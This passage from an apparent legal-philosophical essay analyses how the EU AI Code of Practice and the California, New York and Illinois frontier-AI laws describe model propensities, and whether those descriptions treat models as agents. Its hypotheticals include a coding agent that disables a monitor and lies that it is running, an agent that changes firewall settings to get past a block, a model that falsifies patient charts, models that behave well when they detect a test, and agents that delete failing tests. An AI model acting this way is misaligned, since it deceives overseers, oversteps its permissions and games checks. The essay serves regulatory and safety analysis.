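Four terms in the list of propensities are in quotation marks: "hallucinate", "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding". Appendix 1.4, which defines loss of control, mentions power-seeking behaviour as a possible cause without quotation marks, and resistance to goal modification has none in either place. The quotation marks are therefore weak evidence that the drafters wanted to use these words without endorsing what they imply.

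The quotation marks may only indicate jargon. The list of capabilities also puts "computer use" in quotation marks, even though models can operate computers. Recital 110 puts "self-replicating" in quotation marks right after saying, without them, that models might make copies of themselves. The marks are used too inconsistently to be good evidence for either side.

The Code's ninth recital gives a better way to settle doubts about Appendix 1. Signatories should interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Suppose a provider finds that its model keeps requesting more access rights than its tasks need and wonders whether this is "power-seeking". Under the recital, the provider should consider how likely the behaviour is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, without having to decide whether the model wants power.

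The drafting history also suggests that the drafters had no single theory of machine goals. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). According to RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, the draft's "dangerous model propensities" included misalignment with human intent or values, bias, and lack of reliability and security. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* mentions bias and confabulation, an older word for what the final Code calls hallucination. Neither law firm mentions power-seeking or lawlessness, but each lists only a selection of the propensities, so these summaries don't show when those terms were added.

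The word "dangerous" was gone by July 2025, and the final version introduces all the items as "potential" sources. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research as systemic risks, but the final text classes discriminatory bias as a propensity and the ability to automate AI research as a capability. Loss of control stayed on the list of systemic risks throughout.

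The third draft, of March 2025, shows the drafters' intentions most clearly. It states that measures might need to distinguish "between intentional and unintentional risks, including instances of misalignment". Misalignment is most naturally read here as a kind of unintentional risk, which matches the contrast in Recital 110 between deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. The draft adds that as technology develops, certain models "used in agentic AI systems" might need a further set of measures, which suggests that the drafters did not write the existing measures for agents.

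Some of those drafters took the idea of machines with dangerous goals seriously. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about it, chaired the working group on technical mitigations. But the drafters also had to accommodate hundreds of written comments on each of the first two drafts, from people who presumably held different views of machine minds.

When the Code appeared, its chairs and vice-chairs issued a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute reprints. They worried mainly about the scope of the chapter, which they had written for about 5 to 15 providers, and they wanted the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They did not mention loss of control.

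### Deception, insider threats and lawlessness

The glossary defines deception by its effects, as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". Deception in ordinary English involves an intent to mislead, but this part of the definition does not require one. A fuel gauge that always shows half a tank would satisfy it if the gauge were a model. The word "systematically" excludes occasional mistakes.

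The second half of the Code's definition of deception covers behaviours "to achieve goals that involve evading oversight", such as a model detecting an evaluation and performing below its ability, deliberately or otherwise. The word "including" joins this half to the first, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers. Defenders of the Code therefore cannot dismiss the second half as an illustration, and every signatory's understanding of deception must extend to behaviour that serves a goal.

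The goal need not be the model's own. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. That software evaded oversight to serve the company's goal. The comparison is limited because engineers wrote the software for that purpose, whereas a model might underperform in tests without anyone having programmed it to. Even then, the goal could come from a user's instructions or from what training rewarded. The definition leaves the origin of the goal open, but it supports the prediction reading because an assessor has to recognise a pattern that serves some goal.

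The Code's entry on insider threats uses stronger language. It defines them as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to a company's sensitive resources, or accidental leaks of a model. The examples include industrial spies, disgruntled employees, and a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. Article 55 requires providers to protect the model, and under this entry they should also protect themselves from it. "Hostile" normally describes an attitude, so it comes closest of any word in the Code to treating the model as an agent with aims.

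Signatories must carry out background checks on employees who can reach unreleased models, and train staff to recognise insider threats. To stop a model from removing its own weights, they must run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its code can reach. To reduce the risk of sabotage, they must check the training data for signs of tampering. Unlike a background check, which looks for reasons why a person might turn against an employer, a sandbox works the same way whether the program inside is hostile, faulty or under the control of an outside attacker.

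The rules come closest to treating a model as a responsible agent when they describe the propensity of lawlessness. A model shows this propensity when it acts without reasonable regard to the duties that the law would impose on "similarly situated persons", or to the legally protected interests of the people it affects. Suppose an agent negotiating the sale of a used car tells the buyer that the car has never been in an accident, although the agent has a file that records two. A human salesperson would have a legal duty not to do this, so an assessor can count it as lawless.

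Acting without "regard" for the law could mean that the model has thought about the law and decided to ignore it. An assessor can also judge regard by conduct alone, much as a court decides whether a driver took reasonable care without reconstructing all of the driver's thoughts. This reading is easier to apply to a model, and the Code requires nothing more.

The Code's comparison with a person does apply a human standard to the model, and a critic can fairly object that nobody applies one to an instrument such as a fuel gauge. But the Code refers to duties that "would be imposed" on a person in the model's place. The wording is conditional because the model, unlike a car salesperson, has no such duty.

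## American laws that compare a model's conduct with a human crime

Three American states have enacted laws that compare a model with a person, much as the Code does in its entry on lawlessness. Unlike the Code, which a company can decline to sign, these laws are binding. They also use blunter words, such as "murder" and "theft", so they should give a critic the best examples of lawmakers treating models as agents.

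### California's SB 53

California enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its model-level duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

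A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The act lets the developer choose much of the method, so what the duties cover depends largely on how the act defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

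The definition of catastrophic risk starts with the developer. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that its development, storage, use or deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition then turns to the model, which must do one of these things in the incident:

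- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engage in conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or that, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Helping someone build a weapon is a case of misuse, and a model can do it without any aim of its own. An assessor can count a cyberattack without asking whether it would be a crime if a human committed it. The act does not define "cyberattack" or explain why it treats cyberattacks separately. Hacking offences often require knowing or intentional access, and the drafters may have wanted to avoid the question of whether a model's access meets that requirement.

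"Evading" can describe something that isn't an agent, though it sounds more like the work of one because people who evade the police are trying to. When biologists say that influenza viruses evade antibodies, they mean only that mutated viruses survive where others do not. The harm threshold applies here too, so a model that escapes its developer's control but could do no large-scale damage poses no catastrophic risk under the act.

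Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights that has the same result. An incident also occurs, even without harm, when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

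The words "against" and "to subvert" suggest an opponent and a purpose, so this clause makes the model sound more like an agent than any other clause in the act does. Suppose a coding agent inside a company switches off a monitoring program and then reports that the program is running. Investigators can establish that the report was false, that it kept engineers from noticing the gap, and perhaps that the agent does the same whenever monitoring slows its work. Those findings would be good evidence that the false reports serve to get around the monitoring. The company has to report the incident even if no one has established whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

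The exception for evaluations fits a concern with risk better than one with the model's character, since a lie during a test could reveal as much about a model as a lie outside one. The exception also has a practical explanation, which is that developers might stop deliberately provoking deception in tests if they had to report every instance.

The California legislature's findings are better evidence of what lawmakers assumed, which is the subject of the critic's claim. The findings create no duties, but lawmakers used them to explain their reasoning. In finding (j), the legislature attributes the possible catastrophic risks of advanced AI to "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. It does not say which examples belong to which category, but a loss of control with no malicious user behind it can only be a malfunction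 under this division. The legislature thus described the danger in nearly the words that defenders of model-level duties use.

### New York's two versions and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also result from either a weapon of the kinds California lists or certain conduct by a model.

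The model's conduct must have "no meaningful human intervention". It must also be conduct that, if committed by a human, would be a crime that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or would amount to soliciting or aiding such a crime. An earlier New York State Senate draft used the phrase "limited human intervention", which would have covered conduct that a person partly steered, whereas the final wording covers only cases in which people were barely involved.

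In New York's bill, the words "intent" and "recklessness" describe crimes rather than models. They limit the offences that count to those for which a prosecutor must prove such fault. New York's lawmakers named mental states more openly than any other lawmakers did, but the same bill defines artificial intelligence as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". They may not have thought much about either choice of words, since the definition of AI closely follows an older federal one.

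The June text required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. A company can check its logs to see whether a user requested the behavior, but it cannot tell from the absence of a request whether the cause was a bug, a stray instruction in a web page or something like an aim.

None of this language will take effect, because an amending law of March 2026 repealed the June text and replaced it. The governor had signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes were meant to bring the law closer to California's, and that enforcement will begin in January 2027. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions of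 catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It also copies finding (j), but ends the sentence at "catastrophic risks", which leaves out the division into malicious uses and malfunctions.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, as reported in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law on "the same core regulatory template". The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again match California's. The main new requirement is a yearly independent audit of each large developer from 2028. The law generally takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which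 also gives the penalties.

| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | more than 50 | 100 or more | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Unsupervised conduct that counts | cyberattack; murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it | any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had done it | as in California | as in California |
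| Evading control | a form of catastrophic risk | something to test for | as in California | as in California |
| Incident without a user's request | deceiving the developer | autonomous behaviour nobody requested | as in California | as in California |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

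The amendment made New York's wording less agent-like in one respect and more so in another. It removed the mental states, but it added evading control, which the June text mentioned only as something to test for, to the main definition. New York also dropped a rule that forbade developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These changes make sense as a political bargain over how heavily to regulate. Because New York chose to copy California, they don't show that its lawmakers changed their minds about machine agency.

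### What "if committed by a human" supposes

Most serious crimes combine conduct with a mental element. A thief takes someone's property and intends to keep it, whereas a person who takes the wrong umbrella from a restaurant by mistake has not committed theft. The state laws keep the model's conduct but substitute an imaginary human for the model. They do not specify this human's mental state, although whether the conduct would be a crime depends heavily on that mental state.

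Read most literally, the clause applies only if the model itself had a thief's or murderer's state of mind. This reading would support the critic, because an assessor would have to find real intent in a machine to apply the clause. But if models have no intentions, it would also leave the clause without effect, a result courts try to avoid when interpreting statutes. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". Having to settle whether models have intentions before applying a clause about catastrophes would serve those purposes badly.

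The wording does not support the critic either. Conduct that "would constitute" murder if a human had committed it is not murder when a model does it. The lawmakers evidently thought the model's case lacked something, but they did not say what.

Federal law uses almost the same formula for juvenile delinquency, which it defines as an act by someone under 18 that would have been a crime if an adult had committed it. A 15-year-old who robs a shop intends to rob it, and the formula sets aside only the robber's age. A critic can argue that models likewise have the intention and lack only the legal status. But people also use the formula where no intention exists. A customer who loses coins in a broken vending machine may complain that it would be theft if a shopkeeper did that. Because the formula fits both cases, readers can't tell from it which kind the legislators had in mind.

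On a more generous interpretation, the assessor imagines a human who did what the model did and meant to do it. This avoids any claim about the model's own state of mind, but it covers far too many cases. Suppose a hospital lets a model set drug doses without supervision, and the model confuses milligrams with micrograms and kills 60 patients. A person who gave those doses deliberately would be a murderer, but a person who misread the units would not. If the assessor may always imagine the deliberate version, every fatal malfunction counts as murder, and murder is no longer distinguished from other killing.

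The most workable interpretation lies between these, and counts the model's conduct if it is of a kind that intent would normally explain in a human. For example, the hospital might also have told the model to free up beds. The model then gives excessive doses only to patients who are likely to stay for weeks, alters their charts afterwards, and switches to a second drug when the pharmacy blocks the first. If a nurse did this, a jury would infer intent. An assessor can use the same evidence to classify the model's conduct without drawing a conclusion about what went on inside the model.

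This interpretation gives some support to the prediction reading of the critic's argument, on which regulators must treat a model's behaviour as if it were goal-directed. The assessor has to notice that the altered charts and the second drug serve the same outcome, so the model is at least a goal-directed system. The interpretation gives much less support to the rationale reading, because the reason for preventing the 60 deaths is equally good whether the pattern came from an ill-chosen training reward or the model wanted patients dead.

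The milligram error also kills 60 people, but on this interpretation it is not "murder". The critic can still fairly ask why legislators who cared only about harm would single out harm that looks deliberate.

Legislators have not always limited these laws to conduct that looks deliberate. The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act covered gross negligence, a serious failure to take reasonable care that requires no intent. A dosing system without the most basic check on units might well have met that description. The narrower list that New York later borrowed from California leaves such cases to other law, such as the rules on medical devices and defective products. One reason to single out conduct that looks deliberate is that it is more dangerous in practice. If a pharmacist blocks one drug, that stops a system that confuses the drug's units, but not a system that switches to another drug. Legislators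 can consider that difference without taking a view on whether the second system has a mind.

### Intent as a legal tool

Legal scholars were working on this problem before the state laws existed. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that much of the law makes liability depend on intent, but that current AI programs "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". A company might therefore escape liability by giving a program a task that it would once have given to an employee.

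Ayres and Balkin's solution is to use objective standards, which courts already apply to people. A driver who hits a cyclist is negligent if a reasonable driver would have braked, whatever this driver was thinking. Courts sometimes go further and treat a person as having intended an injury if they acted knowing it was almost certain to follow. Ayres and Balkin propose using both techniques for AI, by presuming that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do and by requiring reasonable care from the people who design and use them.

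Ayres and Balkin deny that programs have intentions but would have the law presume them. The presumption is a legal fiction meant to reach the people behind the program, whom they consider the only responsible parties. They give the example of a language model that invents a list of crimes when a user asks what some person has done. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. It makes no sense to ask this about a model. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, testing and filters.

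The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" fits this theory well. It keeps an extortion within the definition even when no human carried it out, just as Ayres and Balkin think nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. They also explain why the fiction does not wrong models. When courts require proof of a person's actual state of mind, a main reason is to protect human liberty, which today's programs do not have. For instance, the requirement helps keep speakers from censoring themselves for fear of being sued.

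Their claim that AI programs lack intentions covers only the programs of 2024, and a critic might say that it is no longer true of later agents. Objective standards would still work if the claim were false, because they work well for human drivers, who have intentions. That is a considerable advantage in a law that has to last longer than a generation of models.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, criticize the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds. They call this view "metaphysical denial", cite Ayres and Balkin as an example, and think it overestimates how often the law depends on what goes on in minds. The objection is only half fair, because Ayres and Balkin also propose to ascribe intentions to AI systems, and Gervais and Nay cite them for that too. All four want responsibility to end up with people or companies.

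Gervais and Nay add a general account of legal intent as "a normative tool for allocating responsibility". Their clearest example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Zehmer had signed an agreement to sell his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although a corporation has no mind. For AI, Gervais and Nay would ask separately in each area of law whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional, and would then attribute the conduct to the humans or companies behind it.

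On this account, the human comparison in SB 53 only helps to determine which dangers a developer must assess and disclose. A legislature that treats a model's conduct as theft for that purpose need not treat it as theft for any other, and it could consistently declare elsewhere that models have no intentions.

Gervais and Nay do give the critic some support, however. They write that AI behaviour is now so structured and goal-directed that calling it mere mechanical output "strains both common sense and doctrinal coherence". To support this, they tested whether agents keep to an objective through a series of failures and whether they devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Their legal fiction therefore needs some basis in behaviour, since nobody would ascribe an intention to steal to a program that moved money at random. But the behaviour only has to be goal-directed in an undemanding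 sense, and Gervais and Nay explicitly decline to claim that AI systems have consciousness or moral agency.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues would go much further by imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring companies to design the agents to obey them. Christoph Winter, one of the four, is the general editor of the Cambridge commentary on the EU's rules. Their proposal concerns future agents that can do computer work as well as human experts. They think developers no longer need to translate statutes into code, because models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

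The proposal bears on the critic's argument mainly as a contrast with the three state laws, none of which forbids a model to steal. O'Keefe and colleagues call the proposal "a significant change to legal ontology", that is, to the kinds of thing that can have legal duties. They write that the law now always addresses its commands to human beings, even when it regulates corporations or protects animals. People who would welcome legal duties for AI agents thus agree that the law does not yet impose them, which largely undermines the standing reading.

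Even their proposal does not depend on agents having goals of their own. Much of their worry is about obedient agents that would break the law for their principals, which they call "AI henchmen". They worry most about government, where an official might give an agent an order that a human civil servant would refuse. They see their proposal as a complement to holding principals liable, for use where liability works poorly. Their main example is government, because legal immunity often protects officials.

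### Whether the model can take the blame

Some people worry about agent language for the opposite reason, that a company whose model "evaded control" or "committed" extortion might present itself as another victim. The statutes leave little room for this. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and only a large developer can owe them. It owes them if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report an incident, or departs from its framework. It does not owe them for causing a catastrophe or for anything its model does.

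A company therefore cannot answer the charge by blaming the model. If it learns in March that a model has been deceiving its monitors and has told no one by May, the deception is what the company should have reported. The Illinois audits also focus on people. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior staff to be responsible for them and given those staff enough authority.

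A model that hides an incident well may help its developer by postponing the deadline for reporting it. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's deadline works similarly. But an employee who hid the incident, or a sensor that failed to record it, could cause the same delay, so the delay depends on what the company knew and has little to do with describing the model as an agent.

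Lawsuits by victims are a harder case. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315 (the version printed before the bill became law) all leave existing rights and remedies in place. Victims would mostly have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence. A negligence defendant can argue that someone else's independent act broke the link between its carelessness and the harm. A developer would benefit if a court came to see its model as an independent actor of this kind.

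New York's June 2025 text limited a developer's responsibility for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor". The developer was still responsible if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A model is not a human actor, so its conduct could not have triggered the limit.

The amended act drops that provision but keeps a vaguer one. According to the New York State Senate's text, nothing in the act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The act does not define "entity" or "factor", so a developer could try to argue that its own model counts as either one. SB 53 has no such clause.

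This clause probably offers more help than any other enacted text to a company that wants to blame its model, but the help is small. The clause preserves the argument without strengthening it, and "factor" covers a power cut or a software bug as easily as an agent. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also works against the company. It requires a "foreseeable" risk that the developer's own activities will "materially contribute" to a disaster, and courts are reluctant to let a defendant escape liability because of an event it should have foreseen.

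If an unsupervised agent emptied thousands of bank accounts and its developer argued that nobody could have predicted this, the customers' lawyers would read the jury the paragraph on models that evade control from the developer's published risk assessment. The agent language would then help the victims. But a judge might decide that a statute about disclosure has no bearing on negligence, in which case the language would make no difference.

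A gap remains where the victims' claim requires intent, as fraud does. The comparison with a human crime assumes intent in order to define a risk, but it does not attribute that intent to the developer. The agent's conduct would have been theft if a human had committed it, but there may be no one who is guilty of theft. Ayres and Balkin want to close this gap with duties of reasonable care. The gap would exist even if no statute had ever mentioned a model evading anything, because it arises whenever a crime or tort requires intent and no human had any.

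Legislators can also protect developers more directly. In February 2026, five months before SB 315 became law, a senator introduced a different bill in Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Under this bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Because this protection depends on the developer's state of mind and the documents it publishes, a company could describe its model only as a faulty tool and still qualify.

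## Whether a dangerous disposition makes a thing an agent

Step 5 of the critics' argument is that only an agent can have the dispositions behind a loss of control. Neither the Code nor the American statutes explain what a tendency is, or what a thing with tendencies would need to count as an agent. Philosophers disagree about both, but their disagreements are useful here because "agent" can cover anything from a homing torpedo to a person on trial.

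### Glasses, wires and packing material

A wine glass can be fragile without ever cracking, because fragility concerns what would happen if someone struck it. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), which lists "capability", "tendency" and "proclivity" among the words for dispositions. In that usage, both the capabilities and the propensities in the Code are dispositions.

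The definition fails for a glass in thick packing. If someone struck the parcel, the glass would survive, yet it seems as fragile as it was before it was packed. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill even though it won't kill a person who takes the antidote in time.

Other counterexamples involve dispositions that come or go at the moment of testing. C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before they touch. Current would flow on contact, so by the definition the wire was live even while it was dead. The device can also work in reverse and make a live wire dead whenever a hand comes near. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. A thing can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. A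 foam dish isn't fragile, but if a man who hates the sound of foam tears the dish apart whenever someone knocks it, it would break if struck.

Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, tried to save the analysis by adding an intrinsic property. He says a thing is disposed to do M in C if it has an intrinsic property that, if kept long enough, would combine with C to cause M. A live wire has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them, so it counts as live even with the reverse device attached. The packed glass is still a problem, because it keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and doesn't break. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, proposes a further change to deal with masks. Sungho Choi instead defends Lewis's definition. He denies that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, and thinks it is disposed to break only when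 struck without its packing.

These definitions leave no room for degrees, and a language model may respond differently each time to the same prompt. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal suits models better. They hold that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. Suppose two coding agents each meet a failing software test a thousand times in varied settings. One deletes the test 300 times and the other three times. The first is far more disposed to delete failing tests, but a single trial would probably have shown neither deleting it. Alan Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* makes a similar point about dispositions in general, that a thing can have one and yet might not show it when triggered. The weakness of Manley and Wasserman's proposal is that someone has to decide which cases count and how much weight to give each, a difficulty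 that people who design safety tests for models also face.

Many dispositions have a causal basis, a property that produces the behaviour when the trigger occurs. The basis of a glass's fragility is its microstructure. A house of cards is fragile for a different reason, and such cases have led some philosophers to think that having a disposition just means having some property that produces the behaviour. Models could likewise share a disposition that has a different basis in each. One model might resist shutdown because it imitates stories about machines in its training data, and another because training rewarded it for finishing tasks. A third might represent its own survival as something to secure. Only the third basis sounds much like a goal of the model's own, but a law that refers to the propensity covers all three without specifying the basis.

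Lewis also noticed that people can often choose where to locate a disposition. In his example, if he and a certain disc came together, he would have a sensation of yellow. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair has the disposition, and in ordinary cases it doesn't matter which. Likewise, if a model breaks into badly protected servers whenever it has a network connection, the disposition belongs to the model and the servers together as much as to the model alone. People may call it the model's disposition mainly because the provider can change the model but can't change everyone's servers.

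### Safeguards that mask a tendency

Suppose a chatbot would explain how to make a nerve agent, and its provider adds a filter that deletes such answers before users see them. The chatbot keeps the tendency, just as a glass stays fragile when packed, and the tendency shows again once someone obtains the model without the filter. If the provider instead retrains the model until it stops producing such answers, it is trying to change the causal basis of the tendency, much as a manufacturer does by tempering glass.

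Choi would say that the filtered chatbot is disposed to give the answer only when unfiltered. A provider need not take sides, because the Code, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, covers both descriptions. Evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so they can find out what the safeguards were hiding. They must also check whether the safeguards hold up under attack.

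A refusal that the provider has trained into the weights is harder to classify, because the safeguard and the tendency then have the same basis. Choi argues that no inner property can remove a thing's disposition at the moment of the trigger, because a glass that hardened itself at every blow would not be fragile. Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and others disagree. In practice, providers can train the model further and see whether the old answers return. If they return within a few hours, much of the tendency's causal basis was probably still there.

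A model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test resembles Martin's live wire, which goes dead as a hand comes near. The Code also requires evaluators to minimise the risk of such deception. Martin's device needs only a sensor and a switch, so this kind of behaviour can occur without cunning.

Critics can still point to a real difference between models and glasses. A provider may worry that a model will find a way round its filter, but nobody packing a glass has to worry that it will find a way out. Some things without aims do get through their containers, as hydrochloric acid does when it eats through a steel drum. But the acid stays in a glass bottle, while a capable model that meets one barrier might try a different route. The theory of dispositions can easily describe this as a tendency. Whether only agents have it depends on what agency requires.

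### Chemicals and animals in the law

Lawmakers have long regulated things for their inner dispositions. Under the EU's regulation on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals, Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008, suppliers classify a substance by its intrinsic hazards, such as flammability or toxicity. A drum of methanol carries a skull and crossbones whether the buyer runs a paint factory or a university laboratory. How much methanol anyone is likely to swallow or breathe in matters later, in decisions about its use.

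Judges have had to decide whether a chemical disposition was intrinsic. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification of certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen. One of its reasons was that the danger arose when large amounts of dust overloaded the lungs, and the court did not accept that this was an intrinsic property of causing cancer. An appeal against the annulment failed in 2025. The parties were arguing over much the same distinction as Lewis and Choi, although nobody considers the powder an agent.

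A critic can answer that methanol stays where people put it, whereas the worry is that models may start something themselves. The law of dangerous animals covers this case. In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species strictly liable for any damage it does, so the victim need not prove carelessness. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely either to cause severe damage unless restrained or to cause severe damage if they cause any. According to a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, the keeper of an elephant is liable even if it has not escaped and merely stumbles into something.

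For other animals, such as dogs and horses, the victim must prove three things. The damage must be of a kind the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or of a kind likely to be severe if the animal caused it. The likelihood must come from characteristics that the species does not normally have, or has only "at particular times or in particular circumstances". And the keeper must have known of those characteristics. The rules that the act replaced referred to an animal's "vicious or mischievous propensities", so lawyers were using the Code's word "propensities" about animals long before anyone applied it to software.

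The phrase about particular circumstances describes a disposition with a trigger. It was decisive in the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), in which horses had escaped from their field and one collided with a car. The trial judge found that the horses were normally docile, that the fence was adequate and that some unknown event had panicked them, so the owners had not been negligent. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held the owners liable, and the House of Lords agreed in 2003 by three votes to two. A disposition to bolt only when badly frightened was enough for strict liability, without proof that the horses meant any harm.

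American law is similar. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* is an influential summary of the law. Section 22 makes owners of wild animals strictly liable for physical harm the animals cause. Section 23 makes owners of other animals strictly liable for such harm if they know, or have reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies unusual for its kind, and the harm results from those tendencies.

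Under these laws, an animal can start something by itself, but only people are responsible. The Animals Act treats the damage as the keeper's fault for the purposes of several other statutes. If a guard dog bites a trespasser, the keeper can escape liability by showing that it was not unreasonable to keep the dog there for protection, so a court has to consider why the keeper had the dog but need not consider why it bit.

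The animal cases show that liability does not depend on an animal's goals, because the stumbling elephant and the frightened horse fall under the same rules as the attacking dog. They do not show that the law treats animals as having no goals, since everyone involved knows that dogs want things. The comparison with Article 55 is also imperfect, because a dog's keeper is liable for characteristics the keeper knows about, whereas a model provider has to look for such characteristics in its model.

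### Purpose as feedback

Computer scientists use "agent" loosely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, includes anything that one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Another requires a system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Three examples show how much depends on the choice of definition: a thermostat set to 20 degrees, a guard dog chasing an intruder, and a coding agent that a company has asked to install a software package. When the company's firewall blocks the download, the coding agent tries another website, then looks for a copy in an employee's private folder, and finally changes the firewall's settings.

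The oldest of the main accounts has the least demanding standard. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition that the thing reaches in relation to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and defined teleological behaviour more precisely, as purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal corrects what the thing does next. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the idea came from Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict the flight of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft gunners.

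By this standard, a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own. A clock has none because its movement has no final condition to reach, and a gun has none because the aim belongs to the person who fires it. Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

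The thermostat passes this test at the amoeba's level, because the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees switches the heating on and off. The guard dog passes at the cat's level. The coding agent also passes, since each error message changes what it tries next. But when the same model writes one answer to a single question, it receives no signal about its success as it writes, so it is more like Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim. On this account, much of a model's purposefulness comes from the loop of tools and error messages around it, which the Code would classify as an affordance.

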